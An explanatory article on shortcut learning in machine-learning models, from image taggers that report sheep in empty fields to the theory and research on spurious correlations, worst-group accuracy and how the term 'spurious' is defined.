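# Models that learn the wrong thing from their training data, and whether they can explain what they learned

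## How an image model came to see sheep in empty fields

Machine-learning systems learn rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer writes. A system can learn the wrong rule and still answer nearly every example correctly, because it can often rely on something that accompanies the right answer, such as the grass under a sheep instead of the sheep. This fault is called shortcut learning, and it stays hidden as long as the two appear together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes cases in software that handles photographs, chest X-rays, job applications and written arguments.

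In March 2018 Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics who writes the blog AI Weirdness, gave landscape photographs to the image-recognition service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing platform. For the first, a green landscape, the service included sheep in both the caption and the tags. Shane "zoomed all the way in and inspected every speck", and there were no sheep. The service also tagged a second landscape "sheep", although the only sheep were outside the frame, and "rainbow", which she attributed to the wet weather. It reported sheep every time she tried a landscape of this type.

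Shane then asked on Twitter for pictures of sheep in unusual places, and this time the software failed to recognize animals that were there. It labeled a sheep indoors as a cat, and it labeled sheep on leashes, and sheep or goats in people's arms, as dogs. Sheep in cars became dogs or cats, sheep in water became birds or even polar bears, and sheep painted orange became flowers. Goats in trees became birds, or possibly giraffes. Some of these labels may not be Azure's, because Shane mostly used a second program, NeuralTalk2, for the Twitter pictures, and her post, which the magazine Nautilus reprinted as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), does not always identify the program that produced a label.

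### Tags, captions and training

Azure's service had a classifier and a captioner. The classifier scored how well each word on a list applied to an image. In *Computer Vision API (v3.2)*, which documents a later version of the service, Microsoft calls these words tags and explains that they can stand for objects, living beings, scenery or actions. The captioner described the image in a sentence. A user of the forum MetaFilter tried both on a painting of Jesus holding a lamb and posted the output in Lexica's thread *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?* (2018). The classifier scored "person" at 0.98 and "cellphone" at 0.87. The caption was "a man talking on a cell phone", with a confidence of 0.47. No tag mentioned a lamb or any other animal.

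Shane could not look inside the service, but Microsoft's researchers had already published designs for captioners. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes one in which detectors first score the image for words that are common in captions. A language model, based on word statistics from more than 400,000 image descriptions, then builds candidate sentences from the most likely words, and another model ranks the sentences by how well they match the image. In *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild*, Tran, He and colleagues (2016) kept this design, gave it a stronger detector and put the system online for public use. It is unclear whether Azure ran that system in 2018. If it ran something similar, the detectors might have scored "sheep" highly for an image of a hillside, or the language model might have favoured "sheep" once grass and hills had been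 detected. The service gave Shane's fields sheep in the tags as well as in the caption, so the language model is unlikely to be the only cause.

Both stages need a training set, a large collection of examples, each already paired with the right answer, called its label. Much of the training data for captioners came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes a plan to collect more than one and a half million captions for over 330,000 of these images. Five people would independently describe each training image.

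The image model is a neural network, a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. The software runs an image through the network, compares the output with the label, calculates the error as a single number, and then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. It does this repeatedly across the whole training set. Nothing in the procedure refers to animals. A photograph of a flock on a hillside is labeled "sheep", but the label doesn't indicate which part of the picture it describes, so training can reduce the error by using anything in the frame that helps predict the word.

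Developers test the network on held-out images, which they set aside before training, usually at random. This test exposes a network that has only memorised its training pictures. It is poor at detecting one that relies on grass to identify sheep, because the held-out photographs come from the same source and the sheep in them are standing on grass too.

Tran and colleagues found that the quality of their basic system's captions depended heavily on where the images came from. Human raters called 73.4% of the captions good or excellent on held-out COCO images, 44.9% on a second photo collection that had not been used to train the sentence-writing stages, and 31.5% on Instagram pictures. Some of that drop is unrelated to context, because many of the Instagram pictures were heavily filtered or abstract.

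### One rule, two kinds of mistake

The empty fields on their own would fit a duller explanation, that the service was simply too ready to report sheep anywhere. The odd-place pictures count against it, since there the software missed sheep in plain view. A rule that leans on the setting gives both results. As a simplified sketch, suppose the score for "sheep" is a sum:

score = *a* × (woolly animal) + *b* × (grassy hillside)

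The software adds *a* to a picture's score if it contains sheep and *b* if it contains a hillside, then reports sheep if the score reaches a threshold *t*. It will report sheep on an empty hillside if *b* is at least *t*, and it will miss sheep that aren't on a hillside if *a* is less than *t*. Both can be true while the software still correctly reports sheep on a hillside, because that picture scores *a* + *b*.

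| Photograph | A rule about the animal | A rule about the setting | What Shane reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep on a hillside | sheep | sheep | sheep |
| Hillside without sheep | no sheep | sheep | sheep |
| Sheep indoors | sheep | no sheep | cat |
| Room without sheep | no sheep | no sheep | no test |

The two rules give different answers only in the middle rows, and pictures like those, such as a sheep in a kitchen, are rare. When a training set has hardly any of them, training does almost nothing to make the model recognize sheep by the animal itself.

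Shane explained the wrong names in much the same way. A furlike texture with a lot of green gives "sheep", and fur with the shapes of a kitchen gives "cat". For the empty fields, she had suggested a slightly different rule, that "sheep" had come to mean a sort of treeless grassiness, with no fur required. The orange sheep are hard to square with that rule, because colour evidently mattered as well as place. If they were standing in a field, the grass alone should still have produced "sheep", but Shane does not say in her post whether the model gave that tag as well as flowers.

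The giraffes may have a different cause. Shane passed on a rumour that the original training data contained too many of them. In a later interview, Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, she described "giraffe" as one of the answers that came up when a program could not identify an image. A network might therefore default to "giraffe" because the label was common in its training data, regardless of the setting. But giraffes are also often near trees, so the setting would explain just as well why a network labelled a climbing goat as a giraffe. Without the training data, nobody could count the giraffes to decide between the two explanations.

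In August 2018, Shane found a related confusion in a program that works in the opposite direction, a generator that produces pictures from written descriptions. *AttnGAN* (2017) introduced the generator. Shane wrote on AI Weirdness that a version trained only on birds drew them fairly well, while one trained on a broad mixture of subjects drew nearly everything badly. When she asked for sheep, the broad version mixed the animals with the land they stand on. A request for a single sheep produced the animal with wool over all the ground around it. Similarly, the program put boats on water but didn't make them recognisable as boats.

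An image generator's associations are visible in the pictures it makes, and this one had mixed up sheep and pasture. That makes it less likely that seeing sheep in empty fields was a quirk of one company's classifier. The two systems may not be independent evidence, though. *AttnGAN* evaluates its model on COCO, the dataset also used for Microsoft's published captioners, so the shared confusion could come from the same photographs.

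### How far the tests go

Shane was writing for entertainment, and her tests were informal. She chose some of the pictures herself and asked the public for the rest, because they were strange. She did not report how many she tried or how often the software got them right, so there is no error rate. She also had no access to the model's weights or training images. The rule about grass is a good inference from a pattern of mistakes, but her pictures changed several things at once. For example, a sheep in someone's arms is no longer in a field, but its posture is also different and there is a person in the picture.

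Better-controlled evidence that recognition depends on place appeared the same year. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that a commercial tagger from the company Clarifai gave "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow in an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. They then trained a classifier on images from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal sets them off, at ten sites in the American Southwest. They tested it on other images from those sites and on images from nine new sites in the same region with a similar mix of species. The classifier named the wrong animal in 19% of images from the familiar sites and 41% from the new ones.

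When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, both error rates fell by more than half, to 8% at the old sites and just under 20% at the new ones. The rate at the new sites was still more than twice as high. Cropped pictures keep the lighting, the camera's angle and some of the ground, any of which may differ from site to site, so the experiment does not isolate the background as the cause of the remaining difference.

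Vision-language models, newer systems that take a picture and a question and answer in words, make both of the mistakes Shane described. *SpurLens* (2025) compares how well these models recognise objects with and without the things that usually accompany them. On one set of images, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 95.0% when the usual cues were strongly present and 82.4% when they were absent. The study also found that a bird feeder was the cue most likely to make another model, LLaVA, report a bird that was not there.

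*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a case even closer to the empty field, using images in which the target object was missing but its usual surroundings remained. An unmodified model still reported the object at a rate of 61.2% when it was masked out, 64.8% when software had filled the gap to look natural, and 56.0% in images that had the cue but not the object. The researchers built these images to provoke the error, so the rates are little guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. They do show that the surroundings can be enough to cause it. The researchers did not take the results as proof of where in training the association had come from.

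### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

In the training photographs, sheep and grass tend to appear together. This is a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds in the data but is not part of the task, since the detector should also recognize sheep indoors. A shortcut is a rule that relies on such a correlation. It works on the training data and on similar test data, but fails when the accompanying cue, here the grass, is missing or misleading. Some papers, such as *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), treat the two terms as synonyms. The distinction is useful because a spurious correlation in the data does not guarantee that the model will learn a shortcut.

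Geirhos and colleagues illustrated shortcuts with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, so it had learned to use position rather than shape. At least three rules would have passed the first test: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned the position rule, even from the same training pictures.

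With the stars and moons, the researchers could find out what the model had learned because they had made the pictures themselves, knew which cues were in them and could change one cue at a time. This was harder for Shane because she had only a handful of odd photographs, which fit more than one rule the model might have learned, and a commercial service, Azure, which returned tags and captions but gave no reasons for its tags. She later tried questioning Visual Chatbot, a program that answers questions, in another AI Weirdness post.

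## How training on examples produces a shortcut

Empirical risk minimisation is the name for training of the kind described above, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It aims for the lowest average error, or loss, over the training examples:

R(w) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is one of them and yᵢ is its label. A network with weights w outputs f(xᵢ; w) for that example, and the loss ℓ grows as the output moves away from the label. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) adds a small penalty on large weights, as is common.

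The training loss weights every example equally and has no term for how the network arrived at its output. Relying on a cue that is usually right therefore lowers the average loss, even if the cue has nothing to do with the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) traces shortcuts partly to this missing term.

### A thousand photographs

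A hypothetical training set has 500 photographs with sheep and 500 without. Grass appears in 475 of the sheep photographs and 25 of the others, so the rule "grass means sheep" correctly classifies 950 of the 1,000 photographs.

| Group | Photographs | Answers from the grass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep, grass | 475 | all right |
| Sheep, no grass | 25 | all wrong |
| No sheep, grass | 25 | all wrong |
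| No sheep, no grass | 475 | all right |

The rule is right on 950 photographs, or 95%, and should be about as accurate on new photographs from the same source. If the four groups were equal in size, it would be right on 50%, the same as random guessing.

A group here is a set of examples that have the same label and either all contain the cue or all lack it. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is 0% for the grass rule. The 50 photographs in the two small groups are the exceptions to the correlation.

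A rule based on the animal would get all 1,000 photographs right, so it could reach a lower average loss than the grass rule. Empirical risk minimisation, run to completion, should therefore produce the animal rule. To see why a model can still end up with the grass rule, we have to follow the training step by step, and a model with only two weights is enough for that.

### Grass first, then the animal

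Let y be +1 for a photograph with sheep and −1 for one without. Let the grass feature g also be +1 or −1, and let it agree with y in 95% of photographs. The animal feature is always right but faint, so it equals 0.2y. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, G for grass and A for the animal, and adds the results:

score = G × g + A × 0.2y

A positive score means "sheep". Logistic regression, the standard method for a model like this, converts the score into a probability and uses the loss ln(1 + e^(−y × score)). In a typical photograph, where grass and label agree, y × score is 0.2A + G. In an exception, it is 0.2A − G because the grass counts against the right answer.

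Each training step changes a weight by an average over all the photographs. A photograph contributes its feature value times its label, scaled by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. With both weights at zero, that probability is 0.5 for every photograph. The first changes, with a step size of 1, are therefore:

- grass: 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45
- animal: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

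After one step, an indoor sheep scores 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.43, so the model misclassifies it. The model gets every exception wrong and everything else right, just as the grass rule does. The grass weight grew faster because grass was the stronger signal, although it was less reliable. If the animal feature had been y instead of 0.2y, its weight would have changed by 0.5 in the first step, and the model would then have classified all 1,000 photographs correctly.

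Training then continues. Write p for the probability of a wrong answer on a typical photograph, and q for the same probability on an exception. The weights change by:

- grass: 0.95p − 0.05q
- animal: 0.2 × (0.95p + 0.05q)

While A is close to zero, q/p is approximately e^G. The grass weight G stops growing when 0.95p = 0.05q, or e^G = 19, so it first approaches ln 19, about 2.9. At that value, the model gives the grass rule's answer a probability of 95%, which matches how often the rule is right, and the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20.

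The change in the animal weight A is always positive, so A grows without limit. Once 0.2A is large, p is close to e^(−0.2A − G) and q is close to e^(−0.2A + G). The ratio q/p is now e^(2G), so the grass weight G balances at half of ln 19, about 1.5. Because A starts rising while G is still climbing, G peaks at about 2.7, below 2.9, and then falls.

| Stage (step size 1) | Grass weight G | Animal weight A | Score of an indoor sheep |
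|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | −0.43 |
| Grass at its peak, near step 65 | 2.7 | 1.7 | −2.3 |
| Indoor sheep becomes right, near step 600 | 1.8 | 9 | 0 |
| Limit | 1.5 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The model thus follows the grass rule for about 600 steps, and after that it classifies everything correctly, though it still uses the grass. An outdoor sheep always scores about 3 points more than an indoor one, so if something half hides the animal, the model will fail to recognize indoor sheep before outdoor ones.

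*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses almost the same four-group problem. The main difference is a slightly different loss, under which the cue's weight never exceeds half of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. At 95% this limit is again half of ln 19. The paper also proves that the cue's influence relative to the intended feature fades only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it means roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that logistic regression approaches its final balance of weights at this logarithmic rate.

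Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether frequency alone has this effect in neural networks. They built a set of images in which the cue agreed with the label exactly half the time, which made it useless for predicting the label. They then duplicated the images in which it agreed until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. The copies contained no new information, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

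### Memorising the exceptions

In the two-weight model, the exceptions keep increasing the animal weight until it is large enough to classify them correctly. A real network can instead memorize them. Every photograph has details that no other photograph shares, such as the exact arrangement of objects in a particular kitchen, and a network with enough weights can associate those details with the label "sheep". Once it does, its probability of a wrong answer on that photograph is close to zero, and the photograph has almost no further effect on training.

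More training does not necessarily remove the shortcut. Soudry and colleagues proved that, when some setting of the weights gets every example right, logistic regression tends towards the one that achieves a given margin with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Suppose each of the 1,000 photographs also has its own private pattern of size 6, and every photograph must score at least 1 in the right direction. The animal feature can achieve this alone with a weight of 5, whose square is 25. The model can also achieve it with a weight of 1 on grass and 1/3 on the private pattern of each of the 50 exceptions. Each exception then scores 6 × 1/3 − 1 = 1, and the squares add up to about 6.6, so training favours this solution over using the animal feature alone.

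The solution with the smallest weights gives some weight to every feature, including the animal. But a new photograph of a sheep indoors contains no pattern the model has memorised, so its score is about −0.5. When private patterns are available, the model therefore still follows the grass on new photographs, even after unlimited training.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in two image collections. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, models had to tell blond hair from other hair, and the cue was gender. In Waterbirds, they had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue was the background. The researchers varied the size of the models and gave extra weight to the small groups during training, so that each group counted equally.

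On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images and 25.6% of its test images. The largest networks made no mistakes on the training images but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group's test images. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while no model large enough to fit all the training images did better than 42.4%. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger models.

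Small networks also learn shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group results at every size under ordinary empirical risk minimisation, which puts no extra weight on small groups. In large models, the benefit of adding that weight disappeared, because weighting an example more heavily helps little once the network has memorised it.

They argue that this happens because such models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. A model that uses a clean cue has to memorise only the exceptions, whereas one that uses a noisy intended feature has to memorise mistakes spread over the whole training set. Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples supported this account. Larger models did worse on the small groups when 90% of the examples followed the cue, but not when the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the cue with noise.

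Bayat and colleagues compared training with and without private details more directly. They used an artificial version of a task with cows on grass and camels on sand, in which the background agreed with the animal 90% of the time and was the stronger signal. Without private details, the model relied first on the background and later on the animal, much as in the two-weight calculation. With private details, the model memorised the exceptions and kept relying on the background. The researchers also proved that, in this second case, a linear model trained on a very large set of examples almost always follows the background when it makes predictions on new ones.

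### Simple features and conspicuous features

The two-weight model needed only one weight to use the faint animal feature, but recognising a sheep from pixels takes a far more complicated calculation than recognising green. Training tends to settle on a simple rule when a more complicated one would also work, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how strong this bias can be.

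The researchers measured a feature's complexity by counting the thresholds needed to separate the two classes. The simple feature needed one threshold, while a complex feature needed several because the classes alternated in five or seven bands along a line. To find out which feature a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one feature's values across the test examples, which broke its link with the label, and measured the accuracy again.

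In one experiment, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, and each of the seven-band features predicted it perfectly. Small networks reached test accuracies of 94% to 95%. Their accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature, so they were ignoring the perfect predictors. When the researchers removed the simple feature and trained again, accuracy rose to 100%, which shows that the networks were able to learn the seven-band features. Training accuracy in the original experiment was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% possible with the simple feature alone. This suggests that the networks had memorised most of the training examples for which the simple feature predicted the wrong label.

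Shah and colleagues found the same preference in images. They stacked a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing every car with a zero and every truck with a one. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and shuffling the photographs did not change their answers. One of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

These cases are deliberately extreme, since few real cues are as simple as a single threshold or as clean as a printed digit. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the matter as one of degree. It separates a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the paper's artificial data, the intended feature indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the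 cue did so no more often. The researchers then made the cue more available by multiplying its size in the input, the reverse of the factor of 0.2 that made the animal faint.

Some reliance on the cue was justified, because the intended feature was imperfect and the cue carried extra information. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much the best possible classifier would use the cue, and subtracted that from how much the network used it. The difference, which they called shortcut bias, can range from −1 to +1 and was 0.53 in their illustrated example. When the cue was amplified enough, networks preferred it even when it was the worse predictor, and deeper networks had a larger bias.

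The same held when the features were objects in a picture. The researchers drew a circle and a square, and used the colour of each as one feature. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less reliable. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than animals do, so size alone could explain part of the preference for grass. In the Waterbirds pictures, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in the wrong setting.

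Hermann and colleagues found that linear models, which only add up weighted features, had little shortcut bias. The two-weight model is also linear, but it relies on the grass for hundreds of steps. The results probably differ because of the data and the length of training. Both features in their data were sometimes wrong, so logistic regression had a definite best solution and could reach it in a reasonable time. Under those conditions, a linear model's preference for the stronger signal is only temporary. The preference lasted in networks with a hidden layer and a nonlinear step, and a simplified mathematical analysis in the same paper found the same difference between linear models and these networks.

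### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Much of the earlier theory covered linear models or networks trained in simplified ways. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result for a network with one hidden layer trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which computes each step from a random batch of examples. The label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. Neither input is informative alone, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the cue, agrees with the label most of the time.

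The proof divides training into stages. At first both features grow at a similar proportional rate, but the cue has a large head start because it correlates with the label by itself. Then the network becomes confident on the typical examples, which leaves little training signal for learning anything else. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the typical examples and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when there is enough training data for the network to learn the intended rule if the cue were absent.

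The result requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations and did an idealised calculation for a single unit of the network. In the calculation, the cue's contribution to the score first settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. With 5% exceptions that is ln 19, the same value as in the two-weight model. The intended feature then grows at a rate of 0.28 with 5% exceptions but only 0.09 with 1%, so the unit takes longer to learn it when exceptions are rarer. In the simulations with enough exceptions, some units learned the intended rule after about 500 steps while others kept relying on the cue.

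*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) supports the same order of events. In its experiments, the part of the output that came from the cue converged much faster than the part from the intended feature. Its theorem covers early training under the neural tangent kernel, a standard approximation that treats a very wide network as almost linear in its weights.

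*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied a cue's correlation with the label and found that the cue's availability rose with it. Predictivity and availability are therefore harder to separate in practice than in the data that Hermann and colleagues constructed. The same paper describes a shortcut in Waterbirds that the network learned more slowly than the intended label, so learning speed does not reliably identify every shortcut.

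Researchers disagree more sharply about the effect of random batches. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, whereas the noise from small batches favours the intended features. The argument assumes that a network contains separate parts that specialise in different features. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof does use random batches, but very large ones, which have little noise, so both results can be correct. Shah and colleagues searched over batch sizes and other training settings, and their networks still ignored the perfect predictors, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that small batches favour the intended features.

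Sometimes no change to the training procedure would help, because using the cue is the right answer to the problem as posed. If mist or distance hides some of the sheep, grass is useful evidence about what is in the picture. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that there is a trade-off of this kind in regression, the prediction of a number. Relying on the spurious correlation can lower a model's error on data from the same source as the training data. For such data, a shortcut is a fault only if the model is judged by something other than average loss.

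### Why a held-out test misses the shortcut

Like training, a held-out test averages over photographs, and the same share of them follow the cue. In the sheep example that share is 95%, so the grass rule scores about 95%. The 5% it gets wrong looks like ordinary error from blurred pictures or wrong labels. If the source had no exceptions, the grass rule and the animal rule would both score 100%.

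Collecting more photographs in the same way does not help. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish between correlations that come from how people assembled a dataset and those that exist in the world. Sheep spend most of their time on grass, so even a representative sample would contain that correlation. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain systematic links between objects and their backgrounds.

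Memorising the exceptions does not make the shortcut easy to detect either. A network that has memorised them does worse on held-out photographs than on its training set, but when exceptions are 5% of the data, the gap is at most about five percentage points, which developers expect anyway. Bayat and colleagues report that ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds, and 95.6% and 47.2% on CelebA.

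Developers also use held-out accuracy to choose between models, which can favour a model that relies on the shortcut. Suppose one model is right on 98% of typical photographs and 40% of exceptions, and another is right on 95% and 90%. If 5% of the held-out photographs are exceptions, the first model averages 95.1% and the second 94.75%, so the developer keeps the first. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) warns that average accuracy on such data overstates how well a model will do elsewhere.

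Using worst-group accuracy would reverse that choice, but it is harder to measure. In a test set of 1,000 photographs like these, each of the two small groups has only 25 pictures, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% on one of them could easily score 40% or 60%. Someone also has to sort the photographs into groups, and sorting by hand requires knowing which cue to look for. Software can propose groups when nobody has identified the cue, but Delzer and Bender found that the automated tool they tried performed poorly when the groups were very unequal in size.

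## What makes a learned rule wrong, and what would explain it

We have assumed so far that the model in the sheep example is wrong to use grass. This assumption combines the claims that grass is correlated with the label "sheep" in the training data, that the model uses grass, and that using it is a mistake. Counting photographs can test the first claim, and experiments on the model can test the second. Neither can show that using grass is a mistake, because that depends on what people want from the model.

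### Correlation and use

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give a formal condition for correlation. An attribute a is correlated with a label y if

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

so that knowing about the attribute changes the probability of the label. In the earlier example of a thousand photographs, P(sheep) is 0.5 and P(sheep | grass) is 0.95.

A trained model may rely on only some of the correlated attributes. Which ones it uses depends on the model as well as the data. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is correlated with the label "contradiction", but this correlation alone does not show that a model uses the word. Ravuru and Srivastava found that, after training on the same pairs, the language model BERT used several cues for "contradiction" that another model, RoBERTa, ignored.

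They call any pair that meets the condition a spurious correlation. But a woolly animal also changes the probability of "sheep", so the condition alone would count the animal as spurious too. Their method excludes such features earlier, by asking a language model to propose only patterns that are not logically necessary for the task.

Steinmann and colleagues define shortcuts relative to a task. For a given task, some input features are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, even if it is perfect, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. Which features are relevant can change with the task. A program that detects sheep should not rely on the grass around them, but one that maps pasture for a land survey should use the grass and ignore the sheep.

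Other definitions combine the question of whether a cue is in the data with the question of whether the model uses it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) defines spurious features as those that co-occur with the object and that the classifier picks up. This leaves no term for a cue that is in the data but that the model doesn't use, as happened with RoBERTa.

### Four standards for a mistake

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises by chance or from a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that machine-learning researchers seldom use the term this way. Of the 287 papers they classified, only 12 relied on causality. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it failed to generalise (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was unlike human reasoning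 (53). Some papers gave more than one reason. Relevance and human-likeness both concern what the builders intended, so there are roughly four standards to compare: causality, generalisation under distribution shift, intention and fairness.

Under the causal standard, a cue is legitimate if changing it would change the label. Whether grass meets this standard for the label "sheep" depends on whether someone changes the photograph or the pasture. Painting the grass out of a photograph of a sheep does not change the correct label. But if a farmer ploughs up a pasture, the sheep have to move, so grass is one cause of sheep being there. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without this kind of knowledge about the subject.

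Counting how often words appear in positive and negative reviews cannot replace that knowledge, as Eisenstein shows with restaurant reviews. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" is correlated with praise, although changing it to "sushi" would not change a review's verdict. The word "isn't" may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, and so uncorrelated with the verdict, but inserting it can reverse the verdict.

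*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) measures this with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. Both are zero for grass if the animal is clearly visible or clearly absent. The word "not" often has high necessity and low sufficiency, because it can reverse a sentence's meaning but doesn't settle the label by itself. The paper defines spuriousness as one minus sufficiency, so "not" counts as highly spurious even though a good model has to use it.

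Another standard is whether a rule still works under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from its training data. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls a feature stable if P(label | feature) is the same in every environment, and unstable if it varies. Grass is unstable if most pastures in some other region are empty, but the grass rule might work equally well in two sheep-farming valleys. A rule about woolly animals would fail in a shop full of toy sheep. Bell and Wang point out that no rule can generalise to every possible environment, and that researchers rarely specify which environments they mean.

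A learned rule can also be judged by what the model's builders intended, such as that a sheep detector should detect the animal. This standard is hard to apply to complex problems because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, people can hardly ever write the intended solution down, which is why they train a model on examples instead. The available labels also narrow what counts as relevant. Bell and Wang describe a photograph of a person posing with a freshly caught fish, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its only label is "tench", so only the fish counts as relevant, although the photographer might well have thought the angler was the subject.

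Fairness hardly matters when a model tags an empty field as containing sheep. It would matter if an agency counted flocks from photographs to pay subsidies, because the agency would underpay farmers in dry regions if its detector missed sheep on bare ground. Bell and Wang give the example of software that detects abusive posts. Minority groups are often the targets of online abuse, so the correlation between mentioning them and abuse is real and holds under distribution shift. A filter that relies on this correlation is still unfair, because it penalises innocent posts that mention those groups.

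### When the background is good evidence

*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) objects to dismissing background cues as spurious. In one of its examples, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, labelled a photograph "car" when given the whole scene but "plug" when the photograph was cropped tightly to the car. The background misled CLIP in another example, where it recognised a cropped apple but labelled the full picture "tennis ball". The paper also cites an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues on part of ImageNet, in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong.

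Context can also influence a model's prediction more than the object itself does. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that railway tracks made CLIP strongly favour "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the labelled object had nothing to do with trains.

How much a model should rely on grass depends on how clearly the photograph shows the animal. Suppose a photograph shows only a pale shape in mist, equally likely to be a sheep or a rock. In the example data, grass appears in 95% of photographs with sheep and 5% of those without, so it multiplies the odds of a sheep by 19 and raises the probability from 50% to 95%. In an environment where half the photographs without sheep also show grass, it multiplies the odds by only 1.9 and raises the probability to about 66%. Both calculations assume that, once the label is known, grass carries no further information about the shape. *Spuriosity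 Didn't Kill the Classifier* calls features that are independent in this way complementary, and argues that models should adjust their use of unstable features to each environment instead of discarding them.

It is therefore reasonable for a model to use grass as evidence of sheep when mist obscures the view, if it gives the grass a weight that suits the place. This is much harder to defend when the model gives the grass more weight than a sheep in plain view, or reports sheep in a field that is clearly empty.

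### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Some cues are useful even though they mean nothing to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. They call a feature f useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, where x is an image and its label y is +1 or −1. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive after every image is given the small change that lowers y × f(x) the most, and non-robust otherwise.

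The researchers then tested whether a network could learn to classify ordinary pictures from non-robust features alone. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a new label for each training image and altered the pixels slightly until an existing network gave the image that label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. They trained new networks on the altered pictures with the new labels, then tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

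| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% |
| New labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Every class given one fixed new label | 43.7% |

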